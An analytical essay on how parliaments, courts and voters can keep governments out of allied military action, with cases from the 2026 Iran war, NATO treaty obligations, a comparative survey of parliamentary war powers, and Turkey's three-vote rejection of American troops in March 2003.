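# Parliamentary and public vetoes on joining allied military action

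## How domestic vetoes on allied military action work

A domestic veto is the power of a parliament, a court-enforced rule or public opinion to keep a government out of allied military action it would otherwise join. Parliament may vote against sending troops, a constitutional court may enforce a rule that troops cannot deploy until parliament consents, or ministers may conclude that voters would punish them for joining. Governments also turn allies down because they think a war is a bad idea. Such a refusal is not a domestic veto, though the two look much the same from abroad.

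The best-known cases come from three NATO members. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament rejected its government's request to let American troops use Turkish territory for the invasion of Iraq. On 29 August 2013 the British House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against the government's motion on military action in Syria, and the prime minister, David Cameron, accepted the result (Strong 2023, *Does Parliament decide on war?*). The German government needs approval from the Bundestag, the federal parliament, before sending forces on an armed mission abroad.

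Some proposals to limit artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people at all or nearly all intellectual tasks, rely on groups of states to act together against violators. If that action included force, each government would face whatever domestic checks it has on using force.

### Alliances and coalitions

An alliance is a standing treaty in which states promise each other military help under specified conditions. A coalition is a group of states that assembles for one military operation, with or without the backing of an alliance. The same countries can belong to both, which is why people confuse them.

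The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows the difference between an alliance obligation and a request to join a coalition. In March President Trump asked allies for help in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. Most of the governments he approached belonged to NATO. Yet the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, replied that this had "never been envisioned to be, a NATO mission", and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, also held that the war was not a matter for NATO, according to *Merz no military involvement in the Strait of Hormuz*. Both men declined to join a coalition, and neither accepted that NATO membership obliged them to help.

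### The path of a request

In the same war, the United States also asked to use British air bases, and the public record is detailed enough to follow that request from one stage to the next.

The request to join came first to the prime minister and his cabinet, and a request can end there before parliament has heard of it. Starmer (2026), in *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran*, told the Commons on 2 March that Britain had deliberately stayed out of the first American and Israeli strikes. Trump had objected, but Starmer said that it was his duty to judge the national interest and that he stood by his decision.

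The United States then narrowed its request, asking to use British bases to destroy Iran's missiles in their depots and on their launchers. Iran had fired hundreds of missiles and drones at countries that had taken no part in the attack on it, including Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain, and British jets were already shooting down some of these weapons.

Legal advice probably helped to rule out one request for British support and then shaped the next. In a summary of its legal position, the UK Government (2026) argued that a state may use or support force where self-defence is the only feasible means of dealing with an ongoing attack, provided that the force is necessary and proportionate. The summary covered strikes on Iranian missile facilities that had taken part in attacks on regional allies, and it said the UK was taking no part in the wider war. Chatham House (2026), the London foreign-policy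 institute, connected this position with reports that the attorney general, the government's chief legal adviser, may have found the original American and Israeli operation contrary to international law. London and Washington reportedly negotiated the concession to fit that view. Chatham House judged that the British arguments blurred the line between lawful self-defence and an unlawful war.

Starmer announced the permission on 1 March and reported it to the Commons the next day. British law allowed this because the government can use the armed forces under the royal prerogative, without an act or vote of Parliament. A German chancellor who wanted to send ships to the same waters would have had to wait for the Bundestag, which might need days or even weeks, according to DW's *Germany prepares for mission in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

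Voters come last in this order, though ministers think about them from the start. They don't vote on deployments, but they can remove the people who ordered them. Starmer assured the Commons that "we have learned from the mistakes of the past", and most of his listeners will have thought of Iraq. Strong notes that the Syria debate of 2013, ten years after the invasion of Iraq, still focused heavily on whether that invasion had been a mistake. He also shows that a vote in parliament can protect a government at the polls, because the opposition Conservatives' support for the Iraq war in 2003 helped to neutralise it as an issue in the 2005 election.

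### Law, practice and fear of the voters

A legal requirement is the hardest kind of veto to get round. In Germany, according to DW, the constitution and Federal Constitutional Court rulings require any mission abroad to be part of a system of collective security such as the United Nations, NATO or the European Union. The Bundestag must then approve a mandate that sets the task, military assets, area, number of troops and duration. A government that skipped the vote would be acting unlawfully, even if the mission were popular.

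Such requirements also exist outside Europe, and they guarantee a vote without making a refusal likely. Article 152 of Egypt's constitution requires the president to consult the National Defence Council and win the approval of two thirds of lawmakers before sending forces on combat missions abroad. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Egypt's parliament approves military support for Saudi Arabia* that lawmakers gave President Sisi this approval on 26 October 2026, allowing Egypt to help defend the kingdom against missiles and drones from Yemen's Houthi movement. The council, which Sisi chairs, had decided on support eight days earlier.

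In Britain, Parliament's say over military action rests on a constitutional convention rather than a law. Politicians expect each other to follow the convention, but no court enforces it. The UK Parliament's *The Role of Parliament in the UK Constitution* states that Parliament "has no legal role in authorising the use of military force". According to the Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action*, the government undertook in 2011 to let the Commons debate military action beforehand except in an emergency. The prime minister decides what counts as an emergency. In January 2024 British aircraft struck the Houthis without a prior debate, although officials in London and Washington had been considering the strikes for some days. Scholars say a parliament has "parliamentary veto power" when a law or settled practice keeps forces at home until it consents. Germany's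 Bundestag clearly has this power, but whether the Commons does is disputed.

Fear of voters can act as a veto without a parliamentary vote or written rule. Ministers estimate how much a war would hurt them politically, and then do not propose it or propose something smaller. This is the hardest veto to document, because a government may present a concession to public opinion as its own judgement, or cite public opinion to justify a decision it would have made anyway.

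Some European governments refuse to support allied military action because they oppose it themselves, not because parliament or the public stops them. In March 2026, the Spanish defence minister, Margarita Robles, contradicted the White House press secretary, who had announced the day before that Madrid would cooperate with the American military. Robles said the government would not authorise the use of the bases at Rota and Morón for the war, and that this had been its position from the first day (WYSU, 2026). Nothing in her statement suggests that ministers wanted to help but were afraid to, so on that evidence Spain's refusal was government policy rather than a domestic veto. Germany's refusal that month was similar. "It is not our war; we did not start it," the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said in remarks carried by DW. The government rejected the request itself, so the Bundestag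 had nothing to decide.

### Refusing, joining with limits and withdrawing

Refusal is the clearest answer an ally can get, but the refusing country can later extend it. By the end of March, Spain had closed its airspace, as well as the two bases, to American aircraft taking part in the war.

Joining with limits is harder to define because the limits can change. Starmer's permission of 1 March covered strikes on Iranian missiles at their source, from Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean and RAF Fairford in England. On 20 March the government announced that it also covered American operations against the sites Iran was using to attack ships in Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library in *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon's mandate*. Both versions were labelled "defensive". Because there was no parliamentary mandate to amend, ministers could widen the permission by announcing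 it. German ministers have to return to the Bundestag if they want to go beyond the task or area in a mandate.

A partner can join an operation and later withdraw, as Spain did in Iraq in 2004 after an election brought in a new government. This can be worse for the ally than an initial refusal, since commanders have by then planned around the partner's troops. A mandate with an end date makes withdrawal easier to foresee, because everyone knows when the next vote is due.

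Some partners pull back while they are still preparing. In June 2026 Germany moved two naval vessels, the minehunter *Fulda* and the support ship *Mosel*, towards Djibouti to prepare for a multinational mission in Hormuz after the war. Defense News' *Germany moves two ships to Djibouti eyeing multinational Hormuz mission this summer* (2026) listed the conditions for going further: a durable end to hostilities, an international mandate and a separate vote of the Bundestag. The defence ministry meant to seek that vote before the summer recess in July, but within days the government's spokesman was lowering expectations of it, according to DPA's *Berlin plays down chances of Hormuz mandate before summer recess* (2026). After the fighting resumed, the ministry announced on 23 July that both ships would move back to the eastern Mediterranean, as Sprenger (2026) reported in *With no Iran war end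 in sight*. Navy officials acknowledged that the ships were also being moved because their cooling systems could not cope with the warm water of the Gulf of Aden. Germany has one of the strictest parliamentary vetoes in NATO, but here the government's own condition that hostilities end was enough to halt the plan.

### What NATO's members have promised

Whether a refusal breaks a promise depends on its wording. Under Article 5 of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty*, the members agree that an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all. Each member "will assist" the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Members must therefore assist, but each chooses how. One government could meet this obligation by sending an armoured division and another by sending ammunition and field hospitals.

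Under Article 11, members carry out the treaty "in accordance with their respective constitutional processes", which in Germany include a vote of the Bundestag. A parliament that declines to send troops therefore need not put its country in breach. But a member that did nothing for an ally under attack, and could not honestly maintain that no action was necessary, would find it hard to reconcile its inaction with the treaty's words "will assist".

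Some lawyers describe Article 5 differently. *Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (2026), a memorandum by Public International Law & Policy Group and White & Case on what Ukraine might ask of its partners, calls it a binding and automatic guarantee. It contrasts Article 5 with American treaties with the Philippines, South Korea and Japan, under which the United States acts in accordance with its constitutional processes and so decides the nature and extent of its own response. The contrast looks overdrawn, because Article 11 contains nearly the same phrase and Article 5 leaves the choice of action to each member. The memorandum's practical advice is sounder. It warns that making a guarantee for Ukraine subject to constitutional processes would probably create uncertainty, might delay any response and could undermine the guarantee altogether. An attacker would also have some reason to hope for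 a parliament's refusal if the wording made refusal lawful.

NATO's Article 5 did not apply in most of the disputes about domestic vetoes. The invasion of Iraq in 2003, the proposed strikes on Syria in 2013 and the attack on Iran in 2026 were not responses to an armed attack on a NATO member in the area that the treaty covers, so the United States was asking for help that its allies had not promised.

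### Abandonment, entrapment and reliability

Allies have reason to fear both abandonment, when a partner fails to give promised support when it is needed, and entrapment, when a partner draws them into a conflict they would not have chosen. The standard account is *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) by the political scientist Glenn Snyder, which credits the two terms to Michael Mandelbaum and argues that reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A state that backs its ally firmly risks entrapment because the ally may grow bolder, but if it keeps its distance, the ally may come to doubt it and fail to help when it needs support.

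Snyder also observes that a weak or ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally, while a firm and explicit one gives it more leverage over the adversary. A domestic veto has much the same effects as a weak commitment. It protects a country against entrapment and lets its government credibly warn an overconfident ally that "our parliament will never agree." But it also gives the ally more reason to fear abandonment and the adversary less reason to fear the alliance.

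Snyder does not make that application himself. In a footnote, he says that he treats states as single rational actors and sets internal politics aside for the sake of economy. In another footnote, however, he discusses a domestic constraint on Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary before the First World War. Grey felt that domestic and constitutional considerations prevented him from committing Britain unequivocally to France. He eventually warned Germany that Britain could not stay neutral, though too late to affect German decisions, and Snyder infers that the constraints on him were not absolute.

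Researchers disagree about how often entrapment happens. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case in which an American commitment emboldened a partner to court conflict and the United States then fought for it. Weaker pressures, such as concern for America's reputation among its allies, did contribute to its wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. Because the United States is the strongest member of every alliance it belongs to, this evidence is of limited reassurance to a smaller state whose powerful ally starts a war and then asks for bases.

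Reliability here means the likelihood that a partner does what it promised when the occasion arises, which is different from its general willingness to help or its moral blamelessness. In a 2026 article on the duty of collective defence, Rubin argues that a state may justifiably breach that duty if it reasonably believes that its ally is very likely to entrap it soon and it cannot otherwise reduce the danger. A state that did so would still be unreliable by this definition.

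Governments whose requests are refused seldom distinguish between help an ally had promised and help it had not. On 31 March 2026, the day after Spain announced the closure of its airspace, a reporter asked the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about his country's support for NATO's collective defence. Hegseth complained that when the United States asked for help or simple access it met "questions or roadblocks or hesitation", and said the war had shown the world what America's allies would be willing to do. Spain had never promised the access it refused, but Breaking Defense (2026) thought his remarks, and those of other senior officials, seemed to call into question collective defence, which the United States had promised.

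## Which military decisions need a parliament's consent

Some parliaments must approve deployments of their own country's troops but have no vote on letting another country's forces use an air base. Hegseth's complaint in March 2026 was partly about this kind of access.

### The acts a rule covers

The oldest rules concern declarations of war, and they now have little effect because governments hardly ever declare war before fighting. *Parliamentary War Powers Around the World, 1989–2004. A New Dataset* (Wagner, Peters and Glahn, 2010) lists Poland, Portugal, Spain and Thailand among the countries where parliament could vote on declaring war but on no other use of the armed forces.

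Most modern rules concern sending forces abroad, often with exemptions that depend on who runs the mission. Hungary kept a general parliamentary veto but changed its constitution in 2003 so that the government could join NATO and EU missions without a vote. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Romania and Slovakia had similar exemptions. Wagner and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the changes they observed around NATO accession. NATO, where there was unease that a national parliament could overturn an agreed mission, may have pressed for them, or governments may have used accession to escape control at home. The exemptions remove the veto from the missions that NATO allies are most likely to propose, but joining a coalition outside NATO and the EU would probably still require a vote.

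Parliament's power over hosting foreign forces is separate from its power over sending national troops abroad. *Strengthening Parliamentary "War Powers" in Europe* (Dieterich, Hummel and Marschall, 2008) examines whether each parliament's rights cover only national troops or also foreign troops using the country's territory, airspace and bases. Article 92 of Turkey's constitution gives parliament the power to send Turkish forces abroad and "to allow foreign armed forces to be stationed in Turkey". In Spain, by contrast, the government itself announced the refusal of bases in March 2026.

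Cyber operations fit these categories badly. Article 92 applies to sending Turkish forces to foreign countries and Egypt's Article 152 to combat missions abroad, but an operator in Ankara or Cairo can disable a foreign power station without leaving the country. The American War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress when forces enter hostilities, enter foreign territory equipped for combat, or substantially enlarge a combat force already there. A cyber attack could plausibly meet only the first condition, and only if lawyers accept that it amounts to "hostilities".

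### Timing, majorities and who calls the vote

The right to consent before a deployment is far more useful to a parliament than a vote afterwards. As Wagner and colleagues point out, bringing troops home does more military and reputational damage than never sending them. A parliament that would have refused a mission may therefore have good reason to let it continue.

The United States shows how weak a vote held after military action begins can be. Under the War Powers Resolution, the president must withdraw forces from hostilities within 60 days of reporting to Congress, or of the date the report was due, unless Congress authorises them to stay. Presidents have seldom cited the clause that starts this period. In 1999 President Clinton notified Congress of American participation in NATO's Kosovo campaign but did not ask for authorisation, even after the 60 days had passed. President George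 W. Bush obtained approval before invading Iraq, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate, although the common view is that he did not have to ask.

The majority required determines who holds the veto. Until August 2003 Hungary required two thirds of the members attending, so the opposition could block a deployment if it had more than a third of the votes. Egypt's two-thirds rule formally gives a large minority the same power. In Turkey a motion needs a majority of those present, so abstentions have the same effect as votes against, which was decisive in March 2003. Countries also differ in which body must consent. Italy required the consent of both houses, while in Austria a committee of 32 members could consent on parliament's behalf, with less publicity than a full debate.

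Who can call the vote also matters. For minor missions, the German government may circulate its request to members of the Bundestag, and the request counts as approved unless a parliamentary party or 5 per cent of members ask for the full procedure within seven days. A small minority can thus force a debate. French governments used to decide for themselves whether to hold a vote, so they could avoid votes they might lose. President Mitterrand asked for a vote at the start of the Gulf War in January 1991, but Prime Minister Jospin refused one on Kosovo in April 1999 because his majority was divided.

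A parliamentary vote on one deployment does not guarantee a vote on the next. Pakistan's parliament voted in 2015 to stay out of the Saudi-led intervention in Yemen. In October 2026, Pakistan agreed without a parliamentary vote to rapidly send more forces to Saudi Arabia. Shahid (2026) argues in *Analysis-As Munir's military takes on Gulf role, Pakistan's parliament is not involved* that the difference highlighted the military's grip on foreign policy under Field Marshal Asim Munir.

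### Exceptions, expiry and recall

Many countries let the government act first in an emergency and seek approval later. In the survey by Wagner and colleagues, Austria's parliamentary committee had two weeks to object and cancel the mission, while the Czech and Slovak governments had 60 days to obtain consent for certain operations. Other exceptions cover small deployments. Ireland's government could send up to 12 soldiers on its own authority, and Switzerland's could send fewer than 100 for less than three weeks. Such exceptions could cover an ally's request for a few staff officers, but not for a brigade.

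Turkey's exception for treaty obligations could be much larger. Article 92 exempts troop movements that a treaty requires, and on 7 August 2026 Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan announced that they had signed a defence pact, the Mecca Joint Defence Agreement. When Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia increased, Turkish officials promised to complete the legal steps in parliament before considering sending troops, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye mulls providing military assistance to Saudi after parliament’s OK*. The opposition leader Özgür Özel still wanted parliament to review the pact itself. He argued in Hürriyet Daily News' *Mecca defense deal should pass through parliament, Özel says* that the government was undermining both Article 92 and Article 90, which governs how treaties take effect. His concern was reasonable, because a government that could bring an unpublished pact into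 force alone and then treat it as a treaty obligation could avoid the veto. The officials' promise suggests that Ankara was not trying to do this.

A parliament can also give up its veto. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, Turkey's parliament authorised the government to declare war, send troops abroad and admit foreign forces if Turkey came under attack. The cabinet then passed these powers to the general staff, and lawyers disputed whether the constitution allowed any of this. Egypt's mandate of October 2026 similarly leaves the timing and scope of any deployment to the president (Tabikha, 2026, *Egypt's parliament authorises El Sisi to send troops to defend Saudi Arabia*). Uruguay's constitution, by contrast, lets parliament set a date for forces to return. With an end date, the government must ask for consent again to keep forces abroad, so parliament does not have to order a withdrawal.

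Few parliaments will find it easy to recall troops. German law has allowed the Bundestag to demand withdrawal since 2005. *Parlamente in der Friedens- und Sicherheitspolitik*, a review of the field by Mello and Peters (2017), cites research from 2014 that found the Bundestag had never done so. Control of money can also give parliaments some power over a deployment after it begins. Danish governments put a maximum cost in each deployment proposal, so they need parliament's approval again if they exceed the defence budget.

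### Ten countries compared

The last column of this table shows how Wagner and colleagues coded each country. Their survey ended in 2004, before some of the laws listed here were passed.

| Country | Legal text | What parliament votes on | When | Main exceptions and limits | Veto in the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Constitution, Article 92 | Declaring war, sending troops abroad, hosting foreign troops | Before | Treaty obligations; sudden attack while parliament is in recess | Yes (1989–1992 only) |
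| Germany | Constitutional Court ruling of 1994; Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 | Armed deployments abroad | Before, with a power of recall | Rescue operations; shorter procedure for minor missions | Yes, from 1995 |
| Britain | Royal prerogative; convention of prior debate | Nothing in law | Before, if the government offers a vote | Emergencies, as the prime minister judges them | No |
| United States | Constitution, Article I; War Powers Resolution of 1973 | Declaring war; keeping forces in hostilities beyond 60 days | Mostly after | Presidents dispute the Resolution's force | No |
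| France | Constitution, Article 35, as amended in 2008 | Declaring war; continuing an operation beyond four months | After, except for war | The government must inform parliament within three days of the start | No |
| Denmark | Constitutional Act, section 19 | Using military force against a foreign state | Before | Defence against an attack on the realm or Danish forces | Yes |
| Netherlands | Constitution, Articles 96 and 100 | Declaring war; on other missions the government must inform parliament | Before | Compelling reasons can delay the information | No |
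| Spain | Organic Law 5/2005 on National Defence, Article 17 | Missions abroad not directly linked to defending Spain or the national interest | Before | Urgent missions, which need ratification afterwards | No |
| Egypt | Constitution, Article 152 | Declaring war; combat missions abroad | Before, by two thirds | The president must also consult the National Defence Council | Not covered |
| Australia | Constitution, section 68; no deployment law | Nothing | No vote required | The government may ask for an endorsement | No |

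Australia's practice is the simplest. In 2003 the cabinet decided to join the invasion of Iraq, and Prime Minister John Howard announced it at a press conference. He later asked parliament to endorse the decision but made clear that the deployment did not depend on its approval.

The Dutch entry is the most debatable. Wagner and colleagues recorded no veto because the government only had to consult parliament. Dieterich and colleagues, who examined the rules of 2003, put the Netherlands among the countries that require prior approval with some exceptions. They write that parliament could approve or reject a deployment plan but not amend it. The Dutch parliament may therefore have a veto in practice, although the constitution does not give it one.

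### The survey of 49 democracies

To compare many countries, Wagner and colleagues asked, for each country and year, whether parliament could veto a deployment before troops left. They studied constitutions, laws and practice. A country counted as having a veto if its exceptions were minor, such as Ireland's for deployments of up to 12 soldiers, but not if it exempted NATO missions. The researchers recorded a case as inconclusive if politicians disagreed about the rule and practice had not settled it.

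The survey covered only countries with armed forces, and only in years when they scored 9 or 10 on the Polity scale, a standard measure of democracy with a maximum of 10. This produced 616 country-years, each representing one country in one year. Turkey's score fell below 9 after 1992, so the data exclude its parliament's veto of March 2003, one of the most famous of its kind.

Of the 49 countries, 21 had a veto for at least part of the period. In any one year, between 30 and 38 per cent had one. Governments nearly always obeyed the rules. The only clear violation was in 2004, when Chile sent troops to Haiti without the parliamentary consent its law required. An ally can therefore usually learn in advance whether a vote is legally necessary, even if it cannot predict the result.

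Peters and Wagner (2010), in *External Threat and Democratic Institutions*, used the same data to study why some parliaments have a veto and others do not. They measured threat by the share of national income spent on defence and by involvement in militarised disputes with other states, giving recent disputes more weight. Countries under greater threat were less likely to have a veto. In 1999, average defence spending was 1.6 per cent of GDP in countries with a veto and 2.7 per cent in countries without one. After allowing for other influences, Peters and Wagner estimated that an extra percentage point of defence spending that year cut the odds of a veto to about an eighth. Countries with a British constitutional tradition were also less likely to have one.

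The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for its cause is weaker than those odds suggest. Each year's analysis covers about 40 countries or fewer, and the simple difference in defence spending was statistically significant in only 7 of the 16 years, or 10 once the researchers excluded Israel, by far the highest spender. Most countries never changed their rules, so the data mainly compare safer countries with more threatened ones and can't show that a parliament would lose its veto if its country became less safe. Causation might also run the other way, since a government that needs no consent may get into more disputes. Peters and Wagner reply that this cannot explain the result for defence spending, because all the parliaments in the sample control the budget. If they are right, vetoes are most common where governments are more often asked to fight for other countries' security than for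 their own.

### Has parliamentary control grown?

Wagner and colleagues found no trend towards parliamentary control. Between 1989 and 2004, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia abolished their parliaments' vetoes, and only Cyprus introduced one where the government had previously decided alone. Yet Mello and Peters write that parliaments in many democracies have become more involved in security policy since the 1990s. Dirk Peters co-wrote both works, so the two views don't come from rival schools.

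The survey and the later review differ partly because the survey records formal vetoes, while the review also covers informal influence. The British government won a Commons vote on Iraq by 412 to 149 in March 2003, but the survey treated this vote as an exception and coded Britain as having no veto. Mello and Peters describe the Commons' rejection of action in Syria in 2013 as equivalent to an informal veto.

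The survey's count of gains and losses also leaves out countries that settled their rules for the first time. Germany, Lithuania and Switzerland all gained vetoes this way during the period. Adding them to Cyprus would give four gains and four losses, which is still no trend but looks much less like a decline.

The survey also stopped in 2004, and Mello and Peters say that the Iraq war prompted Britain, Spain and France to develop their parliaments' rights further. They also saw signs that parliament's position was weakening in Japan. Under the survey's coding rules, Spain's 2005 law would probably count as a new veto. France's 2008 amendment would not, because it first requires a vote after four months of fighting, and Britain's disputed convention might well be classed as inconclusive. Since the 1990s, parliaments have probably gained more votes and debates than legal vetoes.

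### When an ally asks for an air base

Suppose the United States asks a partner for an air base from which to bomb a third country. American crews would fly the aircraft, and the partner's soldiers would guard the base and supply the fuel.

A Turkish government would have to ask parliament before admitting foreign aircraft, even if Turkey itself would not be using force, because Article 92 of the constitution covers the stationing of foreign forces. To avoid the vote, ministers would need to show that one of the article's exceptions applied, most likely that a treaty already required them to admit the aircraft.

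In Germany, the need for a Bundestag vote on hosting allied bombers would depend on how hosting is classified. The Parliamentary Participation Act covers deployments of Germany's own armed forces abroad, which would exclude German soldiers refuelling bombers at a base in Germany. On that reading, the chancellor could agree without the Bundestag. Opponents would reply that a country takes part in an attack if it lets the bombers take off from its bases. International law gives them some support. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes letting another state use one's territory for an act of aggression. But this applies only if the bombing is itself aggression, and it concerns Germany's obligations to other states rather than the government's obligations to the Bundestag. The case for a vote would be far stronger if German crews refuelled the bombers in the air near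 the target. Denmark's constitution raises the question more directly, because it requires consent for using "military force against any foreign state" and does not mention sending troops abroad.

A British prime minister could lawfully let an ally use a base without a parliamentary vote, as Starmer did in March 2026, whether or not that counted as military action. The classification would still matter politically, because MPs expect a debate before military action, and a government can argue that this convention does not apply if it classifies lending a base as something less.

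In July 2026, Bulgaria's parliament considered a request for American forces to use a Bulgarian air base. A committee approved it first, and the full parliament backed the government's proposal on 22 July, although some expressed concern about being drawn into the Iran war (Associated Press, *Bulgarian Parliament approves US use of air base*, 2026). Wagner and colleagues had coded Bulgaria as having no parliamentary veto from 2003, because its government could join NATO missions without parliament's approval. An American planner relying on that entry would not have expected a vote on the base. Iran had also threatened Bulgaria (Adamowski, *Unfazed by Iran’s threats, Bulgaria moves to aid U.S. military operations*, 2026). A country attacked from a foreign air base is unlikely to care whether the arrangement counts as a use of force under the host's law.

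## Turkey's refusal of American troops in March 2003

In the weeks before the invasion of Iraq, the Turkish government asked parliament to admit 62,000 American troops. The governing party held nearly two thirds of the seats. On 1 March 2003 more members voted for the motion than against it, but it fell three votes short of the majority the constitution requires.

### The northern front and the first vote

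American planners wanted to attack Iraq from Turkey as well as Kuwait, so that Saddam Hussein would have to defend two fronts. American officials began courting the Turkish government in mid-2002, but that government lost the election in November. The Justice and Development Party (AKP), a new party with Islamist roots, won 363 of the 550 seats. Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy secretary of defence, visited Ankara within a week of the AKP taking office. The new ministers were busy with the aftermath of a deep recession, a European Union summit and talks on Cyprus. They turned to the American request only in mid-January, according to *Iraq*, a report written for the US Congress (Migdalovitz, 2003).

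The United States reportedly asked to bring more than 80,000 troops into Turkey, where it had kept 25,000 at the height of the Cold War. In the Gulf War of 1991 it had used Turkish air bases but had not asked to send a ground force. Ankara offered to take 15,000 troops, which the Pentagon thought too few to open a front. The two sides settled on up to 62,000 troops, 255 aircraft and 65 helicopters for six months.

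The government sought parliament's approval in two steps. The first motion allowed American technical and military personnel to spend three months upgrading Turkish bases and ports. Parliament (the TBMM) passed it on 6 February by 308 votes to 193, with nine abstentions, according to its monthly bulletin, *Aylık Bülten* (2003). The session was closed, which MERIP's *Turkey's Dangerous Game* (2003) attributed to the AKP's wish to hide who had supported the motion, since most of the party's members had criticised the American drive for war. Before the vote the AKP's leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, said, "Our moral priority is peace, but our political priority is our dear Turkey."

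About 3,500 Americans could now come to work on the bases. American forces also used the permission to unload vehicles at the port of Iskenderun and drive them to staging sites near the Iraqi border, before parliament had agreed to let anyone fight from there. This may have made a second approval seem like a formality to Washington, but it caused resentment in Turkey, where the press reported on the American ships waiting offshore as if the United States had taken permission for granted.

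### The bargaining over aid

Turkey wanted financial protection against the cost of a war in Iraq. Turks estimated that closing the border with Iraq in the first Gulf crisis had cost them $30 billion to $100 billion, and believed that nobody had compensated them. Reports of what Turkey asked for this time ranged from $32 billion to $92 billion.

The American offer would have cost the US Treasury $6 billion, as Secretary of State Colin Powell later confirmed. Of this, $2 billion was military aid and $4 billion was economic aid, which Turkey could use to secure $24 billion in private loans at lower interest rates. Until those loans arrived, the United States would lend Turkey $8.5 billion directly, which Turkey would repay out of the $24 billion. Press estimates of the package ranged from $15 billion to $30 billion, presumably depending on how they counted the loans. Turkey would also have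 to keep following its International Monetary Fund programme, a condition it disliked.

Turkey also bargained over northern Iraq, where it feared the war would produce a Kurdish state. Under the proposals Migdalovitz describes, perhaps 40,000 Turkish troops would have followed the Americans across the border and occupied a strip about 20 kilometres deep, but they would not have fought Saddam's army.

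Accounts differ on whether Turkey and the United States had a finished deal. Taydaş and Özdamar, who interviewed ministers of the time, write in *A Divided Government, an Ideological Parliament, and an Insecure Leader* (2012) that the two governments reached and signed an agreement in late February. Migdalovitz describes several tentative understandings that the two sides never concluded. Her version fits better with the debate of 1 March, when opposition member Önder Sav quoted foreign minister Yaşar Yakış as saying that he had hoped to finish the talks before the session but had not. If the talks were unfinished, members had to vote on the troops before they could read the terms.

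Yakış later admitted that Ankara had bargained badly, calling its approach a "very serious strategic mistake". The government had assumed that the United States could not do without a northern front and that delay would therefore raise the price, but the Americans worked on other plans instead.

### The silence of the National Security Council

The cabinet signed the second motion on 24 February after a meeting of six and a half hours. Parliament scheduled the debate for 27 February, but it was postponed because no one from the government came to the chamber. The prime minister, Abdullah Gül, hoped for help from the National Security Council, which was to meet on 28 February and brought together the president, leading ministers and the top military commanders. Turkish politicians usually followed the generals' advice, and the armed forces were far more popular than the American request.

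The council gave no advice except to suggest that the government take the motion to parliament. Taydaş and Özdamar cite an experienced Ankara journalist who thought this might be the only meeting in the council's history to produce no comment on a matter of such importance.

The two researchers found three explanations in their interviews. First, the chief of the general staff, Hilmi Özkök, believed that soldiers should keep out of civilian politics, and he held back generals who disagreed. Second, the officers were divided about the war. Some expected it to help them destroy the PKK, the Kurdish guerrilla movement, while others did not trust the Americans to assist. Third, the high command regarded itself as the guardian of secularism and did not want to share the blame for an unpopular decision with the AKP, which it distrusted. AKP leaders told the researchers that the generals had wanted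 the party to fail. Migdalovitz suggests that the commanders may also have thought a party with such a large majority would win without them.

Özkök's account supports the first and the last of these better than the third. On 4 March, three days after the vote, he said that putting pressure on parliament "would not have been democratic". He then argued that Turkey would suffer from the war in any case, and that taking part would at least bring compensation and shorten the fighting. Some members promptly said they would vote differently if the motion came back.

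### The closed session of 1 March

Parliament met on a Saturday afternoon while tens of thousands of people demonstrated nearby against the war. The motion would have allowed the government to send Turkish troops abroad and to admit the American force. The government would have decided the scope, limits and timing of both.

Before the session closed to the public, members argued over whether they could debate the motion at all, an exchange recorded in full in the official minutes, TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2003). Article 92 of the constitution allows the use of force only in cases that are legitimate under international law. Sav, of the secular opposition Republican People's Party (CHP), argued that only the UN Security Council could decide what was legitimate, and that it had not yet done so. His colleague Kemal Anadol said that earlier Turkish decisions, from the Gulf crisis to Somalia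 and Afghanistan, had rested on Security Council resolutions, and the intervention in Cyprus on treaties. President Ahmet Necdet Sezer, a former chief judge of the constitutional court, had publicly taken a similar view.

Salih Kapusuz, answering for the AKP, pointed out that the Security Council had also passed a resolution refusing to recognise the Turkish state in northern Cyprus, and that no Turkish party accepted that resolution as settling the question of legitimacy. For the AKP, he said, legitimacy came from Turkey's constitution and parliament. This was a good debating point, but it left members who had doubts about the war with only their own judgement to rely on.

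Sav also noticed that the motion before parliament would let American aircraft fly through Turkish airspace, but the text the ministers had signed did not include this permission. The speaker, Bülent Arınç, confirmed that his office had received two versions. The prime minister's office had called the difference a clerical error, and Arınç had insisted on a stamped copy before accepting it.

The closed session lasted nearly four hours. The vote was 264 in favour, 250 against and 19 abstaining, and members coming out told reporters that the motion had passed. The CHP's leaders in the chamber then objected under Article 96 of the constitution that 264 was less than half of the 533 members attending. Arınç suspended the sitting for 20 minutes to consult both parties, then announced that the motion had not reached the required majority. RFE/RL (2003), the American-funded broadcaster, cited a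 report that the State Department had already prepared a statement of thanks.

Arınç described the outcome as "neither acceptance nor rejection". Parliament had taken no decision, which mattered for a few days because it left the government free to submit the motion again, though Arınç advised against resubmitting it unchanged.

### The arithmetic of a three-vote defeat

The motion needed 267 votes, a majority of the 533 members present, and fell three short. If the 19 members who abstained had left the chamber instead, a majority of the remaining 514 would have been 258, and the motion would have passed with six votes to spare.

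The motion would have passed if at least six of the 19 members who abstained had been absent. With 527 members present, it would have needed 264 votes, exactly the number it received. It would also have passed if three of the 19 had voted in favour. Since many members first believed that the motion had passed, some of those who abstained may not have realised that they were helping to defeat it.

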